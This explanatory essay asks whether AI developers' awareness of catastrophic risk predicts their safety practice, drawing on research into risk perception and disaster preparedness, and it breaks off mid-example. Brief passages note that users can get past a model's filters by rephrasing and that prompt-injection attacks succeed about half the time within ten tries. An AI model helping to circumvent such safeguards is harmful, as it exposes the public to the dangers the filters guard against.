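# Does awareness of catastrophic risk predict safety practice among AI developers?

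## What counts as awareness, and what counts as safety practice?

AI developers are companies that build artificial intelligence models or systems. Many researchers and some developers believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths, enormous economic loss, or a lasting loss of human control. Studies set different thresholds for a catastrophe. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses expert judgements that count more than one million deaths, or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, as catastrophic. It is an empirical question whether developers that recognise such risks protect against them better than other developers do, but much AI policy assumes the answer.

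Scientists who publish warnings expect someone at the companies to read them and change something. Governments that ask for voluntary commitments expect a company that has publicly acknowledged a risk to spend money on it. Disclosure rules, which require companies to state the risks they face, are based on the assumption that disclosure will change what a company does, or at least help investors and regulators press for change. Saeri and colleagues argue that principles, standards and laws on AI all rely on companies being able to recognise risks and act on them, because only the company can identify and manage the risks of its own systems. They add that nobody had really tested this assumption for the world's largest companies.

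Awareness means knowing about a risk and believing it is real, whether or not one says so in public. Safety practice is what a developer does to reduce the risk, not what it says or promises. Several steps separate awareness from practice, and evidence about one step is often of little use in judging the next.

### From information to an effective measure

The first stage is information, which means somebody has received evidence of a danger. Belief follows if they judge the evidence sound. The later stages are public acknowledgement, an intention to act, an adopted policy, an implemented measure and an effective measure, meaning one that lowers the risk.

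Larkfield, an invented company with 400 employees, is close to releasing a chatbot. An outside tester sends its evaluation team a report that the model gives correct advice on growing a dangerous virus, advice a beginner would struggle to find elsewhere. If the report stays in the team's shared folder, nothing more happens. If it reaches the chief executive, she may decide that the test was unrealistic because growing a virus takes laboratory skill that no chatbot can supply. Larkfield would then have the information, but its chief executive would not believe that the model is dangerous.

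Even if Larkfield's chief executive believes the risk is real, the company's lawyers may remove it from the annual report for fear of lawsuits. The communications staff can just as easily put a paragraph about biological weapons on the website because competitors have one, without anyone senior having thought about the risk. Belief also doesn't guarantee an intention to act. The chief executive may think that a rival will release an equally capable model next month whatever Larkfield does, or that no filter stops a determined user. She then lacks efficacy, the belief that a protective measure works and that one is able to carry it out.

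Suppose she still intends to act. The board may postpone the decision until after the launch, or adopt a policy of "appropriate safeguards" without defining them. Even if the policy is clear, such as no release without a filter on questions about dangerous pathogens, a rushed engineering team may install the filter on the website but forget the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. Once the filter runs everywhere, users may still get past it by rephrasing their questions.

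A safeguard can be in place and still fail often. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to circumvent its safeguards. According to developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Sociologists use the word decoupling for a policy that staff carry out but that does not serve its purpose. They also use it for a policy that a company adopts for appearance while daily work goes on unchanged.

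Public acknowledgement is not a necessary step on this path, because a company can protect people well and say nothing. The other five transitions normally all have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, only about a third of known risks would end up with a working safeguard (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The numbers are made up, but they show how awareness could be widespread and protection patchy even if nobody lied.

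### Whose awareness?

Larkfield's evaluation team knew of the danger before its chief executive did, so a researcher who asked both that week whether Larkfield was aware would have got two different answers. AI practitioners, who do the work, may know a risk first-hand but have no say over the release date. Leaders control budgets and deadlines but depend on the information that reaches them. Because a company has no beliefs of its own, it makes sense to call it aware when the knowledge is in records and routines that bind decisions, such as a register of risks, a release checklist or a named person who must answer for the risk, so that the knowledge remains after whoever first noticed the risk leaves.

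Any of these levels can differ from the others. A founder may talk about human extinction in interviews while the people who build the company's shopping assistant have never opened its safety policy. A policy may stay in place after the people who wrote it stop believing in it. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, borrows an explanation from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" to describe how specialisation keeps each part of an organisation from seeing how its own small departures from the rules add up.

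Risk managers in older industries have built channels to bring staff concerns about risk into company decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends three of them to AI developers: a risk owner responsible for a particular risk, board-level oversight of senior managers' decisions about it, and an audit function independent enough to challenge those managers. If a developer has none of these, its engineers' beliefs are weak evidence of what the company will do. Studies measure awareness at different levels. Surveys and interviews mostly reach practitioners, speeches and signed letters show leaders' views, and published documents show the company's stated position, so a finding at one level does not apply to another without further argument.

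### What outsiders can observe

| Stage | What an outsider can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Research, test results and incident reports that the company could have read | Whether anyone there read them |
| Belief | Survey answers, interviews, leaked messages | The views of people who decline to answer |
| Public acknowledgement | Annual reports, websites, speeches | Whether the speaker means it |
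| Intention | Promises and announced plans | Budgets, and plans that managers dropped early |
| Adopted policy | Published policies | Internal rules and exceptions to them |
| Implemented measure | Some safeguards in released models, and tests that the company reports | Security, internal use of models, unreported tests |
| Effective measure | Outside attacks on safeguards, known incidents | Near misses, and harm that the measure averted |

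Acknowledgement is the easiest of these to count, so it is often used as a proxy for awareness. Saeri and colleagues define it as a public statement in which a company recognises that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not the statement describes a response. They searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for such statements about 24 kinds of risk.

They acknowledge that the proxy understates awareness when a company manages a risk without disclosing it, for instance to protect a competitive advantage, and overstates awareness when a company writes about a risk as a gesture and does nothing else. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they seldom tied a measure to a particular risk, so readers cannot judge whether it suits the danger.

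The two errors need not cancel out, and they probably do not fall on companies at random. Random errors would only make a real link between awareness and practice harder to detect. But a company criticized for poor safety has a motive to talk about risk to placate its critics, and enough such companies could hide a real link altogether. A company with a large compliance department may write thorough disclosures and run thorough checks, which would create a link in the data unrelated to what anyone believes.

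The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety policies remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audit exists. Evidence on whether the policies are effective is even scarcer. The 2025 update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

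### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The policies that researchers study most are safety frameworks, in which companies publish how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. For example, if tests show that a model could give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the company applies stronger security and tighter controls on use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues summarised in 2026, has two such thresholds. If a model is rated "High", meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI must put safeguards in place. If it is rated "Critical", meaning that it could open unprecedented new routes, OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. Other frameworks work differently. Nvidia's scores a model from one to five,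 and the score determines how senior the approving person or committee must be.

Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models available at the time. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

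The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is fairly specific about what a framework should contain. Signatories were to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. In extreme cases, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Anthropic, for one, has since loosened this kind of promise in its own framework. The commitments were voluntary, and companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

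Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, making twenty. By Zhu's count of September 2026, twelve developers have published a framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of these were among the original sixteen. In December 2025, when METR's list had twelve developers, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

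On the path from information to effect, a framework counts only as an adopted policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave most of the twelve frameworks low marks and found commitments so vague that outsiders could not determine whether companies had kept them. Revisions can also be hard to follow. Zhu examined eight revisions that companies had explained, and found that a reader of the explanation could not properly identify 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if a mention of the general class of change is enough. Language models did much of the coding under Zhu's supervision and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

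### Prediction, cause and confounders

Awareness predicts safety practice if knowing which companies are aware helps one guess which are careful. It *causes* safety practice if making a company more aware would make it more careful. An investor choosing between two developers only needs awareness to predict safety practice, but a government that plans to brief chief executives on biological weapons needs awareness to cause it.

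Safety practice can also produce awareness of risk. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models after they tested the models and could not rule out that they would help somebody make a biological weapon. Testing is a safety practice, and here it produced the awareness. A survey taken afterwards would show that the companies were aware of the risk and had good practices, but it would not show which came first.

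A climate policy study cited by Saeri and colleagues shows what evidence of cause looks like. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison with peers matters because energy prices or a recession could have lowered emissions in Britain without any new rule. But the cause in that case was a legal duty to publish, and executives may already have known about their emissions for years.

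A confounder is a third factor that affects both awareness and practice, so the two can be correlated even when neither causes the other. Company size is an obvious one. Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and they estimate the figure at 62% for the largest 1,000. Large companies face more scrutiny from investors and journalists, and they publish more pages that might mention a risk. Wealth matters separately, since a profitable developer can pay for a safety team that a start-up with six months of cash cannot. Country matters too. None of the three Chinese signatories on METR's list, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had published a framework by December 2025, but they work under different national guidance and write for a different public, so the gap may be weak evidence of what their engineers believe.

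Regulation is now harder to rule out as the reason a company has a safety framework. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to write, publish and carry out one. The law applies to companies with revenues above $500 million, about five to eight of them according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, so a developer's wealth now helps determine whether it must have a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies, recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. A framework from 2023 is therefore some evidence of what a company's leaders thought, but one from 2026 may show only that the company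 was responding to regulation.

Founding mission is the hardest confounder to separate from awareness. Anthropic's founders set the company up around safety research, hired people who cared about it and later supported the Californian law, as the company wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). If Anthropic has better safety practices than a rival, the reason could be what its leaders know about catastrophic risk, the sort of people who chose to work there, or the need to protect its reputation.

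Researchers can get around such lasting differences by comparing a company with its own past. A company's mission and home country rarely change, so they cannot explain why it tightened or loosened its safeguards from one year to the next. Zhu's corpus allows this comparison for policies because it includes nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. But the law, the strength of competitors and the capability of models also change over time, often for every developer at once. The British emissions study could compare companies subject to the new rule with similar ones that were not. Researchers studying AI developers seldom have such a good comparison group, because only twelve frameworks have been published and almost every developer is affected by the same competitive race and news coverage.

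## Does giving people more knowledge change how they see a risk?

According to the knowledge-deficit model, people respond poorly to a risk because they lack information, so supplying it will correct their response. The model concerns whether people believe the evidence they receive, which is an early step toward a working safeguard. Researchers have tested it mostly on the general public and found little support for its simple form. People who know more science see hazards much as others do, although a specific, relevant fact can shift beliefs slightly.

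### The model and its origins

A supporter of the view that knowledge changes how people see a risk would argue that nobody can judge the danger of a reactor or a virus well without knowing something about how it works. People who lack this knowledge rely on rumour and gut feeling. As they learn more, their opinions should move towards those of specialists. Information should therefore calm people when specialists think they are too afraid, as many did with nuclear power, and worry them when specialists think they are too relaxed, as with climate change.

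The idea became influential in Britain through the Royal Society's *The public understanding of science* (1985), a report by a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer. Miller, Bauer and colleagues write in *The Public Understanding of Science* that British scientists felt under attack at the time, and the Society, the country's leading scientific academy, decided it had to address public ignorance of science and indifference to it.

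In 1988 researchers in Britain and the United States wrote a set of survey questions on textbook science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. European and American respondents scored poorly. The public was also becoming more sceptical of science, and its lack of knowledge seemed to explain why. Critics later named this reasoning the deficit model, and people who use the term usually mean it as a criticism.

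For a danger that specialists take seriously, two testable claims follow from the model. The first is that ignorance explains low concern, so a survey should find that people who know less worry less. The second is that information raises concern, so an experiment should find that people who receive it worry more than similar people who don't.

### What surveys of knowledge and attitudes found

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. In each survey, they estimated how much more favourably people with higher quiz scores viewed science, or a particular technology, than others of the same age, sex and education. Across their 499 estimates, someone one standard deviation above the average in knowledge (ahead of about five people in six) was on average only 0.08 of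 a standard deviation more favourable. A link of that size accounts for less than 1% of the differences in attitude.

The link is small but robust. Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero, in case they had missed some surveys, and the average only fell to 0.05. The link also varied with the type of knowledge and the subject. The table shows the expected link for each combination, calculated by adding up the coefficients of their statistical model.

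| Favourable attitude towards | General science knowledge | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The estimates for genetic medicine are imprecise. The pattern is clearer for genetically modified food, where general knowledge barely predicts people's opinions and knowledge of genetics predicts them somewhat better. Allum and colleagues concluded that focused knowledge matters most in how people form opinions.

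These numbers don't show that knowledge makes people more concerned about a danger. People who view nuclear power favourably usually fear it less. One environmental science question was whether modern science would solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life, so the small negative figure may partly reflect greater worry among well-informed people.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more about science were more positive about it in every country except Morocco, and the average link of 0.16 was close to the earlier 0.14 for general knowledge and general attitudes. However, the survey measured knowledge with only three questions, one of which asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine, and Sturgis and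 colleagues called the scale sub-optimal.

### Cultural cognition

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested them on basic science and 14 numerical word problems. High scorers were very slightly less worried, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, although under the deficit model they should have been more worried.

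Worldview mattered far more. Respondents who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference with individuals gave climate change an average rating of 3.15, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility gave it 7.4. The two groups were further apart among people who scored well, the opposite of what would be expected if ignorance caused the disagreement. Concern rose slightly with test scores in the egalitarian group (0.08) and fell slightly in the hierarchical group (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

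Kahan and colleagues explain this by cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. They give the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose colleagues may shun him if he says he is anxious about climate change. His opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, so being wrong about it does him no harm. He is better off agreeing with his colleagues, and a good education helps him find arguments for their view. The theory predicts that better reasoning will make groups disagree more wherever beliefs about a risk have become a sign of group membership.

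Nobody in the study received new information, so it tests the claim about ignorance but leaves the claim about information open. The quiz covered electrons and antibiotics, not the climate. The correlations are very small, and Kahan and colleagues called their explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

### Local knowledge and trust

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British hills where farmers graze sheep. Officials at first said there was no risk to health. On 20 June the government imposed a ban of only three weeks on moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected areas.

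*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains why a three-week ban seemed long enough after the Chernobyl accident. Some lamb contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete caesium fast enough to halve the level every 12 days, so such a lamb would be under the limit in about a week if it ate no more caesium. The scientists assumed it wouldn't, because clay soil binds caesium and keeps it out of the grass. But their research came from lowland clay, and the hills have acid, peaty soil where plants can still absorb caesium, so the sheep kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, 26 years after the accident. By Nisbet's count, the restrictions had affected about 9,000 farms.

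Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on long interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. The farmers often knew more than the scientists about things that mattered. In one trial, scientists spread the mineral bentonite on the ground to bind the caesium and fenced sheep into the treated plots. The farmers warned that this would ruin the experiment, because hill sheep are used to roaming and lose condition behind fences. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

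So the experts had a knowledge deficit too, because they understood radiation but not the local soil or sheep. People who live with a hazard often know how it behaves locally, and advice that ignores this knowledge is likely to fail there.

Wynne's other explanation is trust. The farmers couldn't check the caesium readings themselves, so they judged the advice partly by the record of the institutions that gave it. The Sellafield nuclear complex was close by, and the authorities had covered up much about a reactor fire there in 1957. Many farmers wondered whether the contamination really came from Chernobyl. If trust works this way, whether a fact persuades people will depend on who tells them, and a confident reassurance that turns out wrong will make them trust the next message less.

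Later events fit this prediction. According to Nisbet, farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly and were open about what they didn't know. The farmers also helped monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the results with them, but they never stopped distrusting the central ministry.

This is a single case, based mostly on interviews. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questioned Wynne's interpretation that the farmers and scientists were defending their social identities. A simpler explanation is that the farmers sensibly stopped believing the advisers because the advice was wrong and expensive. On either interpretation, the farmers' distrust had little to do with scientific ignorance. Wynne (2008) later asked whether such disputes are about expertise at all, or about what concerns people. Farmers with too many lambs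 and too little grass were afraid of losing their flocks, and a clearer explanation of radiation doses would not have solved the shortage of grass.

### Social amplification of risk

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed another explanation, the social amplification of risk, for why a minor accident can alarm a whole country while a larger danger goes almost unnoticed. Most people hear of a hazard through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends. Each selects what to pass on and adds an interpretation, so concern can grow or fade. Concern should therefore follow publicity more closely than technical severity. The public reaction may then cause further damage, such as lost sales.

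The sheep market is a small example. From August 1986 farmers could sell contaminated sheep if officials marked them with paint, but nobody could slaughter the sheep until their contamination levels had fallen. The price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them cheaply, kept them on cleaner grass and, according to Wynne, resold them at a large profit. The discount was evidently larger than temporary contamination justified, though probably partly because some hill farmers had run out of grass and had to take any offer.

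Kasperson's account is more useful for describing such episodes than for forecasting them, because it allows concern to rise or fall and an analyst can usually find a reason for either afterwards.

### The gateway belief model and the case for information

The gateway belief model gives information a larger role. Few people can assess climate science for themselves, so many rely on what they think scientists believe, and they tend to underestimate how far scientists agree. Under the model, people who are told the true level of agreement should raise their estimate, which is the "gateway" belief. They should then believe more strongly that climate change is real, and then become more supportive of doing something about it.

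Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in 2015 by telling American adults that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The experiment showed that this message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement. Those whose estimates rose also tended to become more convinced that climate change was happening and more worried about it, and these changes went with greater support for public action. These later links are less certain because they rest on associations between people's answers.

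The theory of cultural cognition predicts that telling people what scientists think will backfire among those whose group rejects the conclusion. Most experiments have found no backfire, and in some the message narrowed the gap between political groups. The results are mixed, however, and Kahan has disputed the model behind such messages at length. One explanation for the lack of backfire is that people can revise their estimate of what scientists think without giving up their worldview.

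The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the debate suggests, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Kahan and colleagues measured the general knowledge people already had, while the gateway experiments gave people one fact directly relevant to the question. Similarly, Allum and colleagues found that knowledge of genetics predicted attitudes to genetically modified food better than general scientific knowledge did.

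In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on messages about scientific agreement, most of them on climate change and genetically modified food. The messages raised people's perception of agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the scientific fact by only 0.12. Believing the fact is still a step short of supporting a policy, and further from taking action. However, these are average effects of brief messages, which cost very little to send.

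Other evidence supports the deficit model. Sturgis and colleagues reviewed studies published since 2008 and found that most still linked knowledge to support for science, on subjects from stem cells to nanotechnology. The exceptions mostly involved politically or ethically contested subjects, or particular groups such as conservatives and religious people. In one study, people who knew more about the science of biofuels thought them riskier.

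Some members of the public also accept a version of the deficit model. In *Use of the deficit model in a shared culture of argumentation*, Wright and Nerlich studied public discussion of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, and found people with no scientific training who wanted scientists to communicate better. In its recent follow-up to the 1985 Bodmer report, the Royal Society noted that scientists now engage with the public much more through two-way dialogue, but that many of the problems the original report described still feel relevant.

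The defence succeeds for a modest version of the model, in which a relevant fact from a trusted source changes some people's beliefs a little. It doesn't show that general scientific education will lead the public to share the experts' view of a risk.

### From the public to AI developers

None of these studies tested companies, so their findings don't automatically apply to AI developers. The deficit model assumes that experts have information the audience lacks. But a frontier AI company is often the first to know what its model can do, because it runs the tests. Its evaluation team would learn very little from a government briefing on how chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon. Ignorance of the basic danger is therefore a poor explanation for weak safeguards at such a company.

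Lack of knowledge remains a possible explanation elsewhere in the industry. A small firm that builds on another company's model may never have tested it for dangerous capabilities, and individual AI practitioners may be unfamiliar with basic safety concepts. A chief executive may not have read her own team's report. At Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, making sure the chief executive reads it might be the cheapest improvement.

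Cultural cognition applies only partly to AI developers. Being wrong does Kahan's refinery worker little harm because his belief doesn't affect the hazard. A chief executive who wrongly dismisses a danger may release the model that causes the harm, and her company could face lawsuits or worse. That gives her a reason to get the answer right that the refinery worker lacks, though strangers would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe, which weakens that reason. A junior engineer with no say over the release is closer to the refinery worker. If everyone on his team thinks the danger is exaggerated, he may lose friends and a promotion by disagreeing, and the model will probably ship anyway.

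Expertise may not protect either of them from bad reasoning. If skilled people are better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, a company's talented researchers could produce convincing reasons to doubt an inconvenient test. But this extrapolates from a survey of the American public, and Larkfield's chief executive could also be right that a test was unrealistic.

The gateway belief model is less useful here because it depends on agreement among experts. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so an honest summary of their views could leave an executive less worried than before. A message about expert agreement would make more sense for narrower findings, such as that determined users can often get past a model's safeguards.

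Social amplification could happen inside a company as well as in the press. An evaluator's twenty-page report might become a one-page summary for her manager and then a line on a slide for the board. Each person who shortens it chooses which caveats and warnings to drop, so a serious finding can end up looking minor even if no one tries to suppress it.

Trust and local knowledge apply more directly to AI developers. Developers know things about their own systems that outsiders don't, such as which tools a model can use or how customers connect to it. They may dismiss a warning from an academic or a regulator who gets such details wrong, much as the farmers dismissed the ministry. A developer can also be the outsider who lacks local knowledge, as the ministry was. If it tells a hospital that its model is safe based on tests in English, but the hospital's patients write in Turkish, the nurses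 may discover problems before the developer does.

Among experts, the deficit model holds up best when the missing knowledge is about what works. The government scientists in 1986 knew that caesium was dangerous, had measured it in lamb and had set a limit, but they wrongly thought a three-week wait would solve the problem. Similarly, a developer can know that its model gives dangerous advice without knowing whether a filter will stop determined users, or whether a filter that worked on the last model will work on the next.

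This gap can also affect motivation, since according to protection motivation theory, people act on a threat only if they also believe that a response will work. To close the gap, the developer has to attack its own filter, or pay outsiders to do so, and record how often the attacks succeed. More warnings about biological weapons would not help. Similarly, the scientists would have found their mistake that summer if they had grazed a few sheep on the peat and measured them again after three weeks. Instead, they took about two years to work out the cause.

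## Do people who know about a hazard prepare for it?

Auckland, New Zealand, sits on a field of about fifty small volcanoes, the youngest of which erupted some 600 years ago. Paton and Buergelt (2019), in *Risk, Transformation and Adaptation*, describe a survey of 400 residents that followed a public education programme about the danger. About 92% accepted that an eruption could affect them, but 94% had not prepared. Preparing usually means storing food and water, strapping down the hot water cylinder and agreeing on a household emergency plan. Most of these people had the information that, according to the knowledge-deficit model, the public lacks, and they believed it at least in part, but they had not prepared.

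### What the Auckland figures can support

Many of the residents had apparently decided against preparing, because 237 of the 400 surveyed (59%) said they had no intention of doing so in future. Paton and Buergelt give the share as 63%, but that is a share of only the people who had not prepared (376 people, if they were 94% of the sample). The 59% can be compared with the 92% and the 94% because all three describe the whole sample.

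The numbers probably come from the Auckland Volcanic Hazard Management Survey of 1999, because the city, the education campaign and the approximate sample size all match. In *Information on volcanic and earthquake hazards*, Ballantyne, Paton and colleagues (2000) reported that interviewers telephoned 405 people in February and March, before the campaign, and 405 in May, after it. Residents therefore had at most three months to act on what they had heard. The surveys also sampled different people, so the researchers could compare averages but could not track whether individuals who heard the message acted on it. They called their conclusions tentative for this reason.

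People can also accept that a hazard could affect them without expecting it soon. A woman who agrees that an eruption could affect her may expect it in 500 years and decide that bottled water isn't worth the cupboard space. She may well be right. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people also fail to prepare for dangers they have just lived through. Paton and Buergelt cite official figures showing that, a year after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 75% of those surveyed in areas still exposed to aftershocks had made no preparations.

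One explanation is unrealistic optimism, the belief that misfortune is more likely to happen to other people. *Creating a Resilient New Zealand* (Finnis, 2004), a review for the New Zealand government, gives the example of shoppers in Chicago who estimated that an atomic bomb on the city would kill 97% of its residents. More than 90% of the shoppers expected to be burying the dead or looking after themselves afterwards, and only 2% thought they would be dead.

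Experience of a hazard can correct this optimism, but a mild experience may have the opposite effect. Johnston, Bebbington and colleagues (1999), in *Volcanic hazard perceptions*, surveyed two New Zealand towns before and after the Ruapehu volcano erupted in 1995. Both towns saw intense media coverage, but ash fell only on Hastings, and people's knowledge of the threat and their perceived risk changed significantly only there. The researchers warned that such an eruption could still reduce later preparedness through normalisation bias, in which people who have coped with a small event assume they would cope with a large one.

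### The risk perception paradox

In 2013 Gisela Wachinger and colleagues reviewed research on floods, earthquakes, eruptions and other natural hazards. They found that people who perceive a high risk often don't prepare for it, and called this the "risk perception paradox". They offered three explanations: people may accept the risk for its benefits, leave protection to someone else, or lack the means to protect themselves.

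People commonly accept a risk for its benefits, since places that flood or erupt often have fertile soil, a harbour or a fine view. Residents of the Japanese city of Kagoshima, which lies beside the frequently erupting volcano Sakurajima, have a word for co-existing with it, *kyozon*, but they also prepare for eruptions. After an eruption in 1914, the mayor recognised that ignoring local knowledge of natural warning signs had contributed to the deaths, and he led a new policy that made residents responsible for their own safety. Acceptance therefore explains why people stay near a volcano better than it explains why some don't prepare.

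Warning people about a hazard can unintentionally lead them to leave protection to others. According to Finnis, people in Auckland became less concerned after an education programme because they thought the agencies that had delivered it were responsible for preparing. Outside help after a disaster may have a similar effect. Paton and Buergelt describe a community group in Christchurch that received aid straight after the February 2011 earthquake and so never had to organise itself. When a strong aftershock struck later that year, the group took several weeks to recover, whereas groups that had managed alone in February responded within days. This comparison is based on interviews with a few groups, which may have differed in other ways.

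Some people lack the means to prepare. In a 1992 survey in the San Francisco Bay Area, residents explained why they had not done more to prepare for the next big earthquake. About a third blamed a lack of money and a quarter a lack of time. Another quarter thought that doing more wouldn't help, a doubt that people with plenty of money could share.

### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how people respond to warnings, mainly about their health, and revised it in the 1980s. Researchers now often apply it to natural hazards. The theory describes four steps between a warning and action.

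A woman in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, who sleeps beneath a tall bookcase would first judge how likely a strong earthquake is and how badly the falling bookcase would hurt her. This judgement is called threat appraisal, though surveys usually call it risk perception.

The next step is coping appraisal. She considers whether a steel bracket would hold the bookcase to the wall (response efficacy), whether she could fit one herself (self-efficacy), and how much money and effort it would take. If she thinks the threat is serious and the bracket is a practical solution, she forms an intention to fit it, which Rogers called protection motivation. The last step is to buy the bracket and drill the holes. She may still not do this, for instance because her landlord forbids drilling.

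The theory also covers people who feel threatened but helpless. If the woman expects the whole building to collapse, the bracket seems pointless, and the easiest way to reduce her fear is to stop thinking about earthquakes. A frightening leaflet without instructions might make her less likely to prepare.

### The test after the Meinong earthquake

The Meinong earthquake killed 117 people in Tainan on 6 February 2016. *Residents' Disaster Preparedness after the Meinong Taiwan Earthquake* (Tang and Feng, 2018) used the disaster to test a version of Rogers's theory. Between October 2016 and July 2017, 286 residents rated their beliefs, intentions and preparations on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows each belief's correlation with intending to prepare and with having prepared, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

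| Belief | Correlation with intention | Correlation with preparations made |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Response efficacy | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Obstacles, such as lack of time or money | −0.37 | −0.32 |

People who felt more at risk were somewhat more inclined to prepare but had hardly prepared more than anyone else. Across the whole sample, the average score was 3.5 for intention to prepare and 2.6 for actual preparation. When Tang and Feng included all the beliefs in one statistical model, only self-efficacy and obstacles were still directly linked to preparation. People who felt more at risk also reported slightly more obstacles, which may have held some of them back.

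This supports the theory's claim that fear alone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about what makes people act. Tang and Feng used a convenience sample, three-quarters of their respondents had been to college, and all of them reported their own preparations. The strong result for self-efficacy may arise partly because preparing, such as by fitting a bracket, shows people that they can do it.

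Other studies have produced mixed results on whether people who perceive more risk prepare more. Tang and Feng cite a study of 885 residents in France that, much like their own, found that perceived risk raised intentions to prepare but not actual preparation. They also cite Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry, who reviewed 23 studies and concluded that people who perceived a higher risk tended to prepare more. Ni, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness*, reviewed 35 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found that perceived risk generally promotes preparedness, though in one study they discuss, people who perceived more risk took fewer protective measures, such as planting trees. All but two of the 35 studies were cross-sectional, meaning the researchers measured beliefs and preparations at the same time.

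### How a survey can hide a real effect

Neil Weinstein and Mark Nicolich pointed out in 1993 that measuring risk perception and preparation at the same time causes a problem, because preparing can change how people see the risk. Someone who has put up a flood barrier, for example, has good reason to expect less damage from the next flood.

Suppose that 200 households live beside a river. Half are worried and rate their risk at 8 out of 10, while the other half are relaxed and rate it at 4. Over the next year, 75 of the worried households buy flood barriers but only 25 of the relaxed ones do, so worry has tripled the rate of preparation. Each household with a barrier then feels safer and lowers its rating by two points. A researcher who arrives at the end of the year finds the following:

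| Households | Number | Rating at the start | Rating in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, bought a barrier | 75 | 8 | 6 |
| Relaxed, bought a barrier | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Worried, no barrier | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Relaxed, no barrier | 75 | 4 | 4 |

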